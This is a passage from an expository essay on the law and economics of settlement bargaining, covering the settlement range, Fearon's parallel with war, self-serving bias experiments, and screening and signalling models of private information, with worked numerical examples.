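# Settlement in the Shadow of Trial and the Resolution of Disputes between AI Systems

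## Why most lawsuits settle, and why any trial is a puzzle

A settlement is an agreement that ends a legal dispute without a court deciding it. Usually one side pays the other to give up its claim. Both sides bargain based on what a court would probably order if they failed to agree. Scholars in law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, have modeled this bargaining mathematically for more than fifty years. *The Selection of Disputes at Forty* (Klerman and Lee, 2025) traces the basic model to William Landes, John Gould and Richard Posner, who published their versions in the early 1970s.

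The models easily explain why people settle, but they have more trouble explaining why some people don't. The same reasoning applies wherever two parties can either make a deal or spend resources on a contest. Those parties may include AI agents (AI systems that act for themselves or for a principal), which could fight over a dispute or take it to a court or arbitrator whose ruling reflects the likely result of the fight.

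### How a lawsuit runs

A shopkeeper whose stockroom burned down blames the electrician who wired it and wants $100,000. In the United States, whose courts most of the models describe, her case would go roughly as follows.

She becomes the plaintiff, and the electrician the defendant, when she files a complaint, a document that sets out what he did and what she wants from him. He can answer the complaint, or he can ask the judge to dismiss it because she would have no legal claim even if everything in it were true. If he ignores it, she can win by default. Otherwise the case moves to discovery, when each side can compel the other to hand over evidence such as invoices, emails and answers under oath. After discovery, either side can ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because the evidence leaves nothing for a trial to decide. Any claims that remain go to trial, where a judge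 or jury hears the witnesses and decides who wins. The court then issues a judgment, an order stating who owes what. If the electrician loses and won't pay, the state can take the money from him.

The two of them can settle at any point along the way, including before she files anything.

### The settlement range

Suppose the shopkeeper and the electrician agree about her prospects, and both care only about the average result, not the risk. She has a chance p of winning a sum J. A trial would cost her c₁ and him c₂, for a total of C = c₁ + c₂. Each pays their own lawyers whoever wins, as is usual in America.

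A trial is worth pJ − c₁ to her, so she should accept any payment above that. A trial would cost him pJ + c₂ on average, so he should be willing to pay anything below that. The payments that both prefer to trial make up the settlement range:

pJ − c₁ < payment < pJ + c₂

The width of the range is its top minus its bottom, so pJ cancels and leaves c₁ + c₂, or C, the total cost of a trial. The strength of the claim and the sum at stake determine where the range sits, but they don't affect its width.

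With J = 100 (in thousands of dollars), p = 0.6 and costs of 10 each, she expects 60 − 10 = 50 from a trial and he expects to lose 60 + 10 = 70. Any payment between 50 and 70 leaves both better off than a trial would. The 20 in between is money that would otherwise go to lawyers and experts, and they bargain over how to divide it. If they have equal bargaining power, they split it evenly and settle at 60, which leaves each 10 better off than at trial. If one of them could make a single final offer, that person would keep nearly all of the 20. He would offer slightly more than 50, or she would demand slightly less than 70.

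Some theory supports the even split. As Hubbard (2018) recounts in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, the economist Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1982 that two fully informed parties who take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of offers, will agree at once. If both are patient, they will divide the gain about equally.

In this example the even split equals pJ, the average award, only because the two sides have equal costs. If a trial would cost her 5 and him 25, the range runs from 55 to 85 and its middle is 70. He pays 10 more than the claim is worth on average because a trial would cost him more than it would cost her. So even when both sides are perfectly informed and evenly matched, the settlement differs from the average award in favor of whoever has the lower trial costs.

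The result holds even when the assumptions are relaxed considerably. A party who dislikes risk will give up something extra to avoid a trial, which widens the settlement range. If negotiating costs the two sides S in total, the range narrows to C − S, but it still exists as long as settling is cheaper than going to trial. More importantly, the plaintiff's threat to go to trial must be believable. With p = 0.05 and a cost of 10, the shopkeeper would expect to lose 5 by going to trial, so the electrician might reasonably refuse to pay, expecting her to drop the case. Daughety and Reinganum (2014) note in *Settlement and Trial* that most models assume the threat is believable.

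### Nobody should ever go to trial

But this argument applies to every case. Trials always cost something, so C is always above zero. Whatever the odds and the stakes, both sides would therefore prefer some payment to a trial, and on these assumptions no case should go to trial.

Few civil cases reach trial, at least in American federal courts. In the twelve months to 30 September 2025, those courts closed 407,379 civil cases, of which 1,681 (0.4%) reached trial. The share was 4.3% in 1990, 3.2% in 1995, 1.4% in 2005, 1.1% in 2010 and 2015, and 0.5% in 2020, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts―Civil Cases Terminated, by Action Taken*.

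The latest figure is a bit misleadingly low because Northern Florida alone closed 149,259 cases that year and held 11 trials, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts––Civil Cases Terminated, by District and Action Taken*. The likely reason is a mass of claims over earplugs that 3M made for soldiers. Bloomberg Law's *3M Closes on Defective Earplug Litigation Spanning 390,000 Cases* (2025) reported that a judge in that district had been handling more than 390,000 of these cases and announced in September 2025 that none were left. Without Northern Florida, about 0.65% of cases reached trial (1,670 of 258,120), close to the 0.7% that U.S. Courts gave for 2022 and 2023. Even so, federal civil trials fell from 9,263 in the 1990 reporting year to 1,681 in 2025, while the number of cases closed nearly doubled.

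Subtracting the trial rate from 100% overstates how many cases settle, because many cases end with neither a trial nor a deal. Judges dismiss some and decide others by summary judgment. Some defendants never show up, and some plaintiffs give up. The subtraction gives a settlement rate of more than 99%, and George Priest and Benjamin Klein, whose 1984 article on which disputes reach trial became a classic, made almost exactly this inference. Klerman and Lee put the American settlement rate at around two-thirds. Outside the United States, they report, it is often 20% or lower.

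A case can end without a trial or a settlement. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Civil Cases Terminated, by Nature of Suit and Action Taken* lists 7,269 closed cases over Social Security disability insurance, with 4 trials among them. It also lists 10,656 general habeas corpus petitions under federal law, in which prisoners challenge the legality of their detention, with a single trial. Judges normally decide such cases on the written record, so the lack of trials doesn't mean that most of them settled.

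So "most lawsuits settle" describes American courts fairly well, but not many others. The puzzle also extends beyond trials. Two sides who litigate to summary judgment have paid for lawyers, discovery and months of argument, and they could have split most of that money between them by settling. Their bargaining failed too, even though their case never appears in the trial statistics. Hubbard asks why, if both sides know what a court would do, the plaintiff has to file at all. Filing also costs money, so the simple model explains a lawsuit that settles after a month no better than one that goes to a jury, yet people file millions of suits a year.

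Low settlement rates abroad are harder to interpret. One possibility is that where a court decision is cheap and quick, C is small, so the parties gain little from a deal and a little friction or stubbornness is enough to prevent one. That would fit the algebra, although the basic model still predicts a settlement whenever C is above zero.

### The same puzzle in war

Political scientists encountered this problem when studying war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) observes that wars keep happening even though they are costly, and asks what stops two states from agreeing beforehand to a settlement both would prefer.

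His basic argument is the settlement range again. Let two states dispute some territory, worth 1 to whoever holds all of it. The attacker would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the attacker c₁ and the defender c₂. War is then worth p − c₁ to the attacker and 1 − p − c₂ to the defender. Now consider a deal that gives the attacker a share x of the territory and leaves the defender the rest. Both prefer it to war whenever

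p − c₁ < x < p + c₂

and the gap between the two ends is, once more, the total cost of the contest. If the attacker has a 60% chance of winning and each side's losses would equal a tenth of what the territory is worth, any deal that hands over between 50% and 70% of it beats fighting. The argument needs a good that the states can divide, or some way to compensate each other if they can't, and it needs states that don't enjoy gambling for its own sake.

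The terms pair off as follows.

| Lawsuit | War |
|---|---|
| Sum at stake (J) | Disputed territory or other prize |
| Plaintiff's chance of winning (p) | Attacker's chance of winning (p) |
| Trial | War |
| Judgment | Conquest |
| Legal costs | War costs |
| Settlement | Peace deal |

Fearon uses the argument against several popular explanations of war, and his objections also apply well to lawsuits. One explanation is that a state goes to war when it expects to gain more than it loses. Our shopkeeper also expects to gain from a trial, 50 on average, which explains why she doesn't drop the claim but not why she would turn down an offer of 60.

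Fearon argues more broadly that war is always wasteful in hindsight, even for the winner. Suppose the shopkeeper wins her trial. She ends up with 90 after costs, the electrician is down 110, and the other 20 has gone to legal costs. Both would have been better off if he had paid her the 100 at the start. He wouldn't have agreed to that, since he had a 40% chance of owing her nothing. But both would have agreed to 60, because they knew before the trial that it would cost them 20 between them. To explain a trial or a war, we have to identify what kept the parties from using that knowledge to settle.

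Hubbard describes a legal claim and then a territorial one in nearly the same words, and concludes that there is a single "puzzle of conflict". He finds it odd that the two literatures remain separate and suggests, half joking, that lawyers may not care to study war and scholars of international relations may not care to study litigation. The only work he names that connects them is a recent study by Saul Levmore and Ariel Porat. This is a little unfair to Fearon, who wrote in a footnote in 1995 that his analysis "runs exactly parallel" to research on pretrial bargaining and pointed readers to a survey of it, so people in at least one of the fields knew about the connection. Still, Hubbard is right that little exchange between the fields followed.

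### Who enforces the deal

The parallel with war has one major gap, which is enforcement. When the shopkeeper and the electrician settle for 60, they sign a contract, and if he stops paying halfway through, she can go back to court and have the state collect the rest. The state enforces judgments in the same way. When two countries sign a peace deal, there is often nobody to enforce it if one of them grows stronger in five years and wants more than its share.

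Fearon calls this condition anarchy, meaning that no authority can police agreements. He argues that anarchy matters when it undermines a deal, because one side can see that the other will later have a reason to break it. Many writers have argued that wars happen because nothing prevents them, but Fearon replies that the lack of such an authority is no reason to fight when a deal would do less damage.

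Another difference is that an army that wins a war already occupies the territory, whereas a plaintiff who wins a trial has a judgment that is worth something only because the state will enforce it. A court meant to replace fights between parties that no state controls would have to get its rulings obeyed without a state's help.

### What could go wrong

If both sides can see a deal that is better for them than a trial, something must be preventing them from settling. The oldest suggested explanation is optimism, where each side overrates its chances so much that no settlement is acceptable to both. Another is private information, where one side knows something about the case and the other, unable to trust what it is told, guesses wrong. Daughety and Reinganum list both, along with intransigence, the wish to have one's day in court whatever the cost. Settlement can also fail when both sides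 have the same information. A party may be unable to convince the other that it will keep the deal, the thing in dispute may be impossible to divide, or a defendant may benefit from stalling.

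## Optimism: when both sides expect to win

The shopkeeper and the electrician always had a deal available because they agreed about her chances. Landes, Gould and Posner dropped that assumption and let each side hold its own estimate of p. Call hers p₁ and his p₂. She won't take less than p₁J − c₁ and he won't pay more than p₂J + c₂, so no payment suits both when

p₁J − c₁ > p₂J + c₂

Collecting the costs on one side and dividing by J gives the condition for a trial:

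p₁ − p₂ > C/J

With J = 100 and C = 20, the threshold is 0.2. Suppose the plaintiff puts her chances of winning at 0.7 and the defendant puts them at 0.4, a gap of 0.3. She will accept no less than 60 and he will pay no more than 50, so they go to trial. If she instead puts her chances at 0.65 and he puts them at 0.55, the gap is only 0.1. She would accept anything above 55 and he would pay anything below 65, so they can settle.

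Two people can both be badly wrong about her chance of winning and still settle, because only the gap between their estimates counts. If her real chance is 0.5 but she puts it at 0.9 and he puts it at 0.85, they have plenty of room for a deal. When the stakes are higher, a smaller gap is enough to cause a trial. If J rises to 1,000 and a trial still costs 20, they go to court whenever the gap is above 0.02, though in practice people spend more on bigger cases. If they disagree about the size of the award as well as the odds, they go to trial when the award she expects exceeds the one he expects by more than C.

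If no payment beats a trial for both sides, two people who care only about money won't settle. But this reasoning also assumes that they will settle whenever such a payment exists, which depends on how they bargain. With a range of 55 to 65, she may insist on 64 while he insists on 56, each waiting for the other to give in. Hubbard shows that even fully informed parties who can bargain for free may fail to settle before a lawsuit, because the defendant can gain by dragging out the talks.

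### Same file, different predictions

Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein, Samuel Issacharoff and Colin Camerer tested whether people form such gaps, most famously in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995). In their experiments, a motorcyclist sues a driver for $100,000 after a collision. One student plays the plaintiff and another the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of testimony, and each knows the other has read them. A judge has also read the testimony and set an award, which the students don't see. Each student predicts the award and earns a reward for coming close. They then bargain, and if they don't settle, the judge's award applies.

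Both students have the same information about the case, so a systematic gap between plaintiffs' and defendants' predictions must come from their roles. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) reports that plaintiffs' predictions averaged almost twice those of defendants, and calls this a self-serving bias.

The gap alone wouldn't prove that bias prevents deals, since stubborn people might both predict extreme awards and refuse to compromise. So in the 1995 experiment, some students learned their roles before reading the file and others only afterward. Those who knew their roles while reading settled less often.

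Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. They again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role first, but the effect was much smaller. In a Bayesian analysis of the new data, no effect was more likely than an effect. They still call the replication a success, which seems fair if that means only that the effect went in the same direction. They also found that the effect of knowing one's role came entirely from people giving more weight to the legal arguments that helped their own side.

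The 1997 experiment tested a way to remove the bias. Forty-nine pairs of MBA students had 30 minutes to settle the motorcycle case, and each student paid $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. In about half the pairs, both students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case. The two students' predictions of the award differed by an average of $4,676 in these pairs, compared with $21,783 in the others. Only 4% of the pairs that made the lists failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others, and their legal fees were about half as high.

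The samples are small (9 failures out of 26 pairs, compared with 1 out of 23). The instructions also told students that disputants often overlook their own weaknesses and are then surprised by the judge, so some may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. But a warning alone hadn't worked in earlier experiments. People whom Babcock and her colleagues told about the bias expected to see it in their opponents but thought they were immune themselves.

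The size of the gap predicted which talks would fail. It averaged $6,562 among pairs who settled and $41,800 among pairs who didn't. But thirty minutes without a deal cost the two students at least $50,000 in combined fees, so even the average failing pair should have had a settlement range at the start. One possible reason they failed is that fees already spent no longer count. After a few rounds without a deal, a gap of $41,800 exceeds the fees still to come, and the range disappears. Another is that people reject offers they consider unfair, even when accepting would leave them better off. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, treat the bias mainly as one about fairness, and the formula leaves fairness out.

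### Do lawyers know better?

Law students, unlike MBA students, are supposed to be trained to see both sides of a case. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, tested whether they still favor the side they are assigned, using 391 students at two leading American law schools. The students held a mock Supreme Court argument in a real insider-trading case, and each was randomly assigned to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a justice. Afterwards Spamann asked them who would win. Half of the government's counsel predicted a government victory, compared with 20% of the defendant's counsel and 40% of the justices.

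Most of the students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less. Spamann's reminder to some of them that they were now giving an opinion as a "neutral, sober observer" had no detectable effect. The students made yes-or-no predictions, so the difference of 30 percentage points doesn't mean the two sides' estimates of p were 0.3 apart. Spamann points out that the difference is also consistent with 70% of the students having no bias.

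Experience doesn't seem to prevent overoptimism. In *Forming beliefs about adjudicated outcomes* (1995), only people playing roles they knew well from experience were too optimistic. In *Insightful or Wishful* (2010), Goodman-Delahunty, Granhag and colleagues asked 481 American attorneys, each with a case set for trial, to name a minimum goal and estimate their chance of reaching it. Of those who put their chance at 86% or more, only 70% succeeded, according to UCI News' *Lawyers tend to be overconfident about case outcomes, study finds*. Virginia Lawyers Weekly (2025) reported that years in practice made no measurable difference to accuracy, and neither did asking lawyers why they might fall short. The MBA students did improve after a similar exercise, but the two studies measured different things. Listing weaknesses could bring two opponents' predictions closer together without making either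 accurate.

Lawyers' actual decisions look even worse at first. *Let's Not Make a Deal* (Kiser, Asher and McShane 2008) covers 2,054 California cases in which each side rejected the other's last proposal and went to trial or arbitration. A refusal counts as an error if the result was no better than the rejected proposal. By that measure, plaintiffs erred in 61.2% of cases and defendants in 24.3%. The average error cost plaintiffs $43,100 and defendants $1.14 million. Earlier studies of California cases, by Samuel Gross and Kent Syverud and by Jeffrey Rachlinski, found similar error rates.

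But a refusal can turn out badly without being a mistake. If the shopkeeper has a 60% chance of winning 100 and refuses an offer of 30, she has chosen well. She will still lose 40% of the time, and Kiser, Asher and McShane would then count her refusal as an error. Their averages show how much this distinction matters. The last row of the table below combines their three groups, weighted by the number of cases in each.

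| Who erred | Share of cases | Defendant's last offer | Plaintiff's last demand | Award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff | 61.2% | $48,700 | $565,800 | $5,700 |
| Defendant | 24.3% | $222,400 | $770,900 | $1,910,900 |
| Neither | 14.5% | $191,300 | $918,600 | $467,800 |
| All cases | 100% | about $112,000 | about $667,000 | about $536,000 |

On average, plaintiffs won far more than defendants had offered, and defendants paid less than plaintiffs had demanded, so before legal costs neither group lost by refusing the other's last proposal. A few very large awards probably drive these averages, and most individual plaintiffs would have done better to settle. But the error rates alone are weak evidence of optimism, because plaintiffs who knew their odds perfectly could still have a 61% error rate if they turned down small offers for a modest chance at a large award.

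### Why doesn't a refusal change anyone's mind?

Hubbard reports a different objection, raised by theorists writing on both litigation and war, that optimism should fade as the two sides bargain. Suppose the shopkeeper puts her chance of winning at 0.7 and demands 60, and the electrician refuses. She knows that a trial would cost him 10, so his refusal suggests that he puts her chance below 0.5. If she thinks he is as sensible as she is, she should suspect that he has noticed something she missed, and lower her estimate. He should likewise raise his estimate of her chance when she refuses 50. As they keep talking, their estimates should move closer until they can agree on a deal.

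The argument relies on a common prior, the assumption that two people with the same information would hold the same probabilities, so any disagreement must come from something only one of them has seen. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people with a common prior each know the other's estimate, know that the other knows theirs, and so on, their estimates must be equal. In real bargaining, a refusal may be a bluff, so each side has reason to learn only a little from it. But if optimism survives long talks between people who understand each other's positions, they must be biased or have started from different priors.

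The experiments suggest that bias survives because people who expect their opponents to be biased, but not themselves, can explain away every refusal. When she sees him reject 60, she concludes that he is fooling himself and learns nothing about the case.

In *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism*, Vasserman and Yildiz (2018) instead let the two sides start with different views of how the judge will decide. Each knows what the other thinks, so neither learns anything from a refusal. New evidence that could change their minds may arrive before the trial, and in the model they settle as soon as it does. Until then, optimism can give both a reason to wait, because each expects the evidence to persuade the other.

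A disagreement too small to cause a trial can still delay settlement, because waiting costs much less than a trial. The pair with estimates of 0.65 and 0.55 could settle under the original condition. But suppose an engineer will report in three months on whether the wiring caused the fire, and both accept that the report will decide the case. He will pay her 100 if the report finds that the wiring caused it, and nothing otherwise. Waiting costs each of them 2. She expects to get 65 − 2 = 63 by waiting, and he expects to pay 55 + 2 = 57, so no payment today suits both, and they settle only when the report arrives.

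As the trial date approaches, less time remains for new evidence to appear, and the cost of the trial becomes the main factor in deciding whether to settle. *Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* predicts that the two sides will settle immediately, at some point before the deadline, at the deadline, or never, depending on how optimistic they are.

If priors can differ without limit, a theorist can explain any trial by assuming a large enough disagreement, so it is fair to ask where the priors come from. How people respond to evidence also depends on whether they disagree because of different priors or bias. People who only started with different priors will agree after a clear enough report, but people who weigh evidence in their own favor may each read an ambiguous report as good news. The replication by Hippel and Hoeppner points toward bias, which would also limit how much a neutral forecast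 of the verdict could bring the sides together.

### How many trials does optimism cause?

In the laboratory, researchers can measure optimism directly and use it to predict which talks will fail. Babcock and colleagues cite a field study of contract talks for public school teachers that also linked self-serving bias to impasse. It is much harder to work out how many real trials optimism causes, partly because researchers rarely see what both sides privately believed. They may see demands and offers, but a plaintiff who demands $667,000 may be willing to accept half that.

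Studies of lawyers whose cases are heading for trial can also overstate how overconfident lawyers are in general. If lawyers were unbiased and overestimated their chances as often as they underestimated them, most pairs would settle. The pairs that went to trial would be those in which both sides happened to be too confident, an idea that Priest and Klein used to predict which disputes reach trial. A survey of only those lawyers would find plenty of overconfidence even though the profession as a whole was unbiased. Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues drew their sample from cases set for trial, so some of the overconfidence they found may have arisen this way. Lawyers also choose their clients, as Spamann notes, and may prefer the side they already believed in. Classroom experiments rule out both explanations by assigning sides at random, but both remain possible for practicing lawyers.

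Finally, two sides can expect different outcomes even when neither misjudges the evidence it has seen. Suppose the electrician has invoices showing that another contractor rewired the stockroom a month before the fire. He expects to win because of them, and the shopkeeper, who has never seen them, expects to win too.

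## Private information: screening and signalling models of settlement

The electrician could show the shopkeeper his invoices, but some of what he knows is harder to prove. He may remember that he tested the circuit twice, or that he never tested it. If he tells her his case is strong, she has no reason to believe him, because he would say so even if it were weak.

Friedman and Wittman (2003), in *Litigation with Symmetric Bargaining and Two-Sided Incomplete Information*, point out that some facts stay private even after discovery, such as the argument a lawyer plans to make to the jury. A plaintiff who knows that the judge favors her side won't mention it, because the defendant would then ask for a different judge.

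Private information can cause trials even if neither side is biased and each reasons perfectly about what the other might know. How often this happens depends partly on who makes the settlement offer. In a screening model, the uninformed side makes the offer and learns something from the answer. In a signalling model, the informed side makes the offer, which may reveal what that side knows.

### Screening: one demand for many possible defendants

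Bebchuk (1984) built the standard screening model in *Litigation and Settlement under Imperfect Information*. Suppose the electrician knows p, the shopkeeper's chance of winning, but the shopkeeper knows only how likely each value of p is. She makes a single demand, S, and he either pays it or goes to trial.

A trial would cost him pJ + c₂ on average, so he pays if that is more than S. Her demand therefore sets a cutoff p*, where p*J + c₂ = S. Of the electricians she might be facing, those with weaker cases (p above p*) pay, and those with stronger cases refuse.

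Let F(x) be the probability that p is below x, and f(x) the density, which measures how tightly the possible values are packed around x. Her average result is

(1 − F(p*))(p*J + c₂) + ∫ (xJ − c₁) f(x) dx

with the integral running from the lowest possible p up to p*. The first part is the money from settlements and the second is what she gets from trials. Setting the derivative with respect to p* to zero gives the condition for her best demand:

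(1 − F(p*))J = f(p*)C

The left side is her gain from raising the cutoff slightly. Her demand goes up by J times the increase in the cutoff, and she collects the extra from everyone who still pays. The right side is her loss from the electricians at the cutoff, who now refuse. Each would have paid her p*J + c₂, but at trial she gets only p*J − c₁, so she loses C, the costs of both sides. She loses his costs as well as her own because her demand included what he would save by avoiding trial. She faces a similar tradeoff when she sets prices in her shop, where a higher price earns more per sale but drives some customers away.

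Now suppose p is equally likely to take any value between 0.2 and 0.6, J = 100, and costs are 10 each. Here is how she does with different demands.

| Demand | Who pays | Share of cases tried | Her average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Everyone | 0% | 30 |
| 40 | p above 0.3 | 25% | 33.75 |
| 50 | p above 0.4 | 50% | 35 |
| 60 | p above 0.5 | 75% | 33.75 |
| 70 | Nobody | 100% | 30 |

Her best demand is 50, which puts the cutoff at 0.4 and sends half the cases to trial. She could settle every case by asking for 30, but she does better on average by asking for more and risking a trial. The electricians who refuse have the best defenses, so plaintiffs win only 30% of the trials, although they would win 40% if every case were tried.

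These trials happen only because he knows more about p than she does. If he knew no more than she does, both would use the average of 0.4. He would expect a trial to cost him 50, and the same demand of 50 would settle every case. Daughety (1997) makes this comparison more generally in *Settlement* and reaches the same result.

### What changes the trial rate

When every value of p in a range of width w is equally likely, f is 1/w, and 1 − F(p*) is the distance from p* to the top of the range, divided by w. Putting these into Bebchuk's condition gives a cutoff C/J below the top of the range, so

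trial rate = 1 − C/(wJ), or zero if that is negative

The rate depends on how the cost of a trial, C, compares with wJ, the width in money of her uncertainty about the expected award. In the example wJ is 40 and C is 20, so half the cases go to trial. If costs rise to 15 each, the rate falls to 25%. If costs stay at 10 each but she knows that p is between 0.3 and 0.5, w is 0.2 and the rate is zero, because she demands 40 and he pays however strong his case is. In the original example, doubling J to 200 raises the rate to 75% if costs stay the same, but the rate remains 50% if costs double too.

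*Economic Theories of Settlement Bargaining* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2005) shows that shifting trial costs from one side to the other doesn't change the share of cases that go to trial. If a trial costs the plaintiff 5 and the defendant 15, the plaintiff demands 55 instead of 50, and half the cases still go to trial.

The formula suggests why settlement might be rarer in countries with cheap courts, which the basic model couldn't explain. With private information, a small C means she loses little when he refuses, so she demands more and he is more likely to refuse. Cheaper trials don't necessarily save money overall. Cutting the cost from 15 to 5 for each side raises the trial rate from 25% to 75%, so average spending on trials stays at 7.5 per dispute.

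The exact formula holds only when all values in the range are equally likely. For other distributions, one has to use the condition for p* directly, and a few unusually strong defendants at the bottom of a wide range may matter much less than w suggests.

### Signalling: the informed side makes the demand

In *Settlement and Litigation Under Alternative Legal Systems*, Reinganum and Wilde modelled a plaintiff who moves first and knows something the defendant doesn't. They published the final version of the model in 1986.

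Suppose the electrician admits fault, so p = 1, but only the shopkeeper knows how much stock she lost. It was worth either 60 or 100, and a court would find out which. A trial again costs each of them 10. If he knew the loss, he would pay up to 70 to settle a loss of 60 and up to 110 to settle a loss of 100, so those are the natural amounts for her to demand.

If he always paid, a shopkeeper with a small loss would also demand 110. So he has to refuse that demand some of the time, with a probability r high enough to make copying unprofitable. A shopkeeper with a small loss can have 70 for certain. If she demands 110 instead, she gets it with probability 1 − r, and otherwise goes to trial and ends up with 60 − 10 = 50. She is honest as long as

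70 ≥ 110(1 − r) + 50r

which means r must be at least 2/3. A shopkeeper with a large loss still prefers to demand 110. She gets it a third of the time and 90 from a trial the rest of the time, an average of about 97, compared with 70 if she asked for less.

A refusal reduces the shopkeeper's payoff from 110 to 90 if the loss is large and from 110 to 50 if it is small, so refusals mainly deter a shopkeeper with a small loss from making the large demand. With two possible losses, Daughety gives the refusal rate as the gap between them divided by the sum of that gap and the combined trial costs, C, which here is 40/60. Higher costs make each refusal a stronger deterrent, so the defendant can refuse less often. With costs of 15 each, he would refuse 57% of the large demands.

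Now let the loss be anything from 60 to 100. She demands the amount of her loss plus 10, and he refuses more often the more she asks. By asking for one dollar more she gains a dollar whenever he pays, which has probability 1 − r, but she also raises the chance of a refusal, and each refusal costs her C. Honest demands are best for her only if the two effects balance at every level, so 1 − r = C × (the rate at which r rises with her demand). Starting from no refusals at 70, this gives

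r = 1 − e^(−(S − 70)/C)

He refuses 63% of demands for 90 and 86% of demands for 110.

Oddly, the defendant sometimes refuses a demand for 110 even though he knows that every such demand in this equilibrium is honest. Paying and going to trial each cost him 110, so he has no reason to prefer either, or to refuse at exactly the rate that keeps other plaintiffs honest. This behavior makes more sense for an insurer with thousands of claims, which would attract inflated ones if it always paid.

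The model has other equilibria. Any refusal rate from 2/3 to 1 would keep the shopkeeper with the small loss honest, and Reinganum and Wilde also describe equilibria in which plaintiffs with different losses make the same demand. Theorists usually select the lowest rate, which also wastes the least money, by adding assumptions about how the defendant would interpret an unexpected demand.

The deterrent works only if the court can discover the real loss. If a judge would award the same sum to both shopkeepers, the one with the small loss would have no more to fear from a trial than the other. Daughety describes a model in which the judge sometimes has to guess the loss and can see what the plaintiff demanded in the settlement talks. When the judge relies more on that demand, more plaintiffs with different losses make the same high demand. American courts generally don't admit settlement proposals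 as evidence, which limits this problem.

### The same dispute with each side moving first

Suppose half of all shopkeepers have the small loss, and the electrician makes the offer instead. A shopkeeper with the small loss would accept 50, and one with the large loss would accept 90. Offering 90 settles every case. Offering 50 settles only the small-loss cases, and he pays 110 in each of the others, which go to trial, so his average cost is 80. He therefore offers 50, and half the cases go to trial, compared with a third when the shopkeeper makes the demand.

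But if three-quarters of shopkeepers have the large loss, offering 50 costs him 95 on average, so he offers 90 and nobody goes to trial. When the shopkeeper makes the demand, he refuses two-thirds of the large demands as before, and half of all cases go to trial. The share of large demands he refuses doesn't depend on how common large losses are, but his best offer does. If losses are spread evenly between 60 and 100, 50% of cases go to trial when he makes the offer and about 57% when she makes the demand. So there is no general rule for which side should go first.

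In both models, the cases that go to trial tend to be those in which the informed side has the stronger position. In the screening model, every case above a cutoff strength is tried and none below it is. In the signalling model, some cases of nearly every strength go to trial, but stronger ones do so more often.

Private information can also help or hurt the person who holds it. In the screening example where the shopkeeper demands 50, an electrician with p = 0.6 pays 50, but she would have demanded 70 if she had known how weak his case was. An electrician with p = 0.3 gains nothing, because a trial costs him 40 on average, which is what she would have demanded if she had known his p. The shopkeeper averages 35 instead of the 50 she would get if she could see p. Trial costs account for 10 of the difference, and the electricians with weak cases keep the other 5.

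In the signalling model, only the person with the secret loses money because of it. The shopkeeper with the large loss would get 110 if the defendant could see her loss, but she averages about 97. He pays the same on average as he would if he knew her loss. As Daughety and Reinganum note, she would be better off if he knew it, but she can't easily prove it because she would have a reason to exaggerate.

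The two models also differ in what people learn. Daughety and Reinganum (2013), in *Revelation and Suppression of Private Information in Settlement Bargaining Models*, explain that after a settlement in the screening model, the uninformed side knows only that the case was on the settling side of the cutoff. The full truth comes out only at trial. In the signalling model, the defendant infers the plaintiff's exact loss from her demand, but nobody else learns it if they keep the settlement confidential.

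### When both sides have secrets

The shopkeeper may know what she lost while the electrician knows how careful he was. Urs Schweizer modeled this in 1989, with two possible values for each secret and the plaintiff making the demand. Her demand both reveals her own secret (signalling) and sorts the defendants by theirs (screening). Daughety reports that later work with a continuous range of values found the same pattern, whichever side made the offer.

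In Friedman and Wittman's model, both sides move at the same time. Each side privately sees a number within the range of possible judgments, say 0 to 100, and the court will award the average of the two numbers. The plaintiff sends a demand and the defendant sends an offer to a third party, possibly a computer. If the offer is at least as high as the demand, they settle halfway between the two. If not, they go to trial.

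When a trial costs each side 10, her equilibrium demand is two-thirds of her number plus 30, and his offer is two-thirds of his number plus about 3.3, apart from limits at the extremes. If both see 50, she demands 63.3 and he offers 36.7, so they go to trial even though their evidence is identical. They settle only if his number is at least 40 higher than hers, so 82% of cases are tried. The share of cases tried falls to 32% if a trial costs each side 20, and to zero if it costs each side about 33, a third of the range.

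Each side bargains hard partly because the other's agreement suggests it could have got better terms. If the defendant accepts the plaintiff's demand, his private evidence probably points to a high award, and she could have asked for more. In the optimism model, two parties with the same estimate always have a deal available. In this model, they can fail to reach one even when the defendant's private evidence is worse for him than the plaintiff's suggests.

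A better bargaining procedure might not remove these trials, because in 1983 Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved limits on what any procedure can achieve. They considered a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them, where it isn't certain that the buyer values it more. If both take part voluntarily and no outsider adds money, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the buyer values the object more. The seller can gain by overstating her value and the buyer by understating his, and the payments needed to remove these incentives would exceed the gains from the sale.

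Their theorem doesn't carry over directly, because settling a lawsuit always saves C, whereas a sale may not be worth making. But similar reasoning gives a limit for lawsuits. In the first screening example, a procedure that settles every case must set the same payment for every electrician, since otherwise each would claim to have whatever p led to the lowest payment. An electrician with p = 0.2 will pay at most 20 + 10 = 30. The shopkeeper won't take less than 30, because she would average 40 − 10 = 30 by taking every case to trial. A payment of exactly 30 is therefore just acceptable to both.

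Half the cases in this example go to trial because she alone can make a demand and prefers an average of 35 to a certain 30, not because private information makes trials unavoidable. But if p could be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, she would want at least 40, and the electrician with the best defense would still pay no more than 30, so no voluntary procedure could settle every case unless someone paid the difference or made the hidden fact visible. If the values of p are evenly spread, settling every case is possible only if wJ is no more than 2C.

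### Estimates from real disputes

Nobody records what a defendant privately knew, so economists infer it. They assume the parties behaved as a particular model predicts, then work out what distribution of private information would produce the settlements and trials in the data. With those estimates, they can simulate what would happen under different rules.

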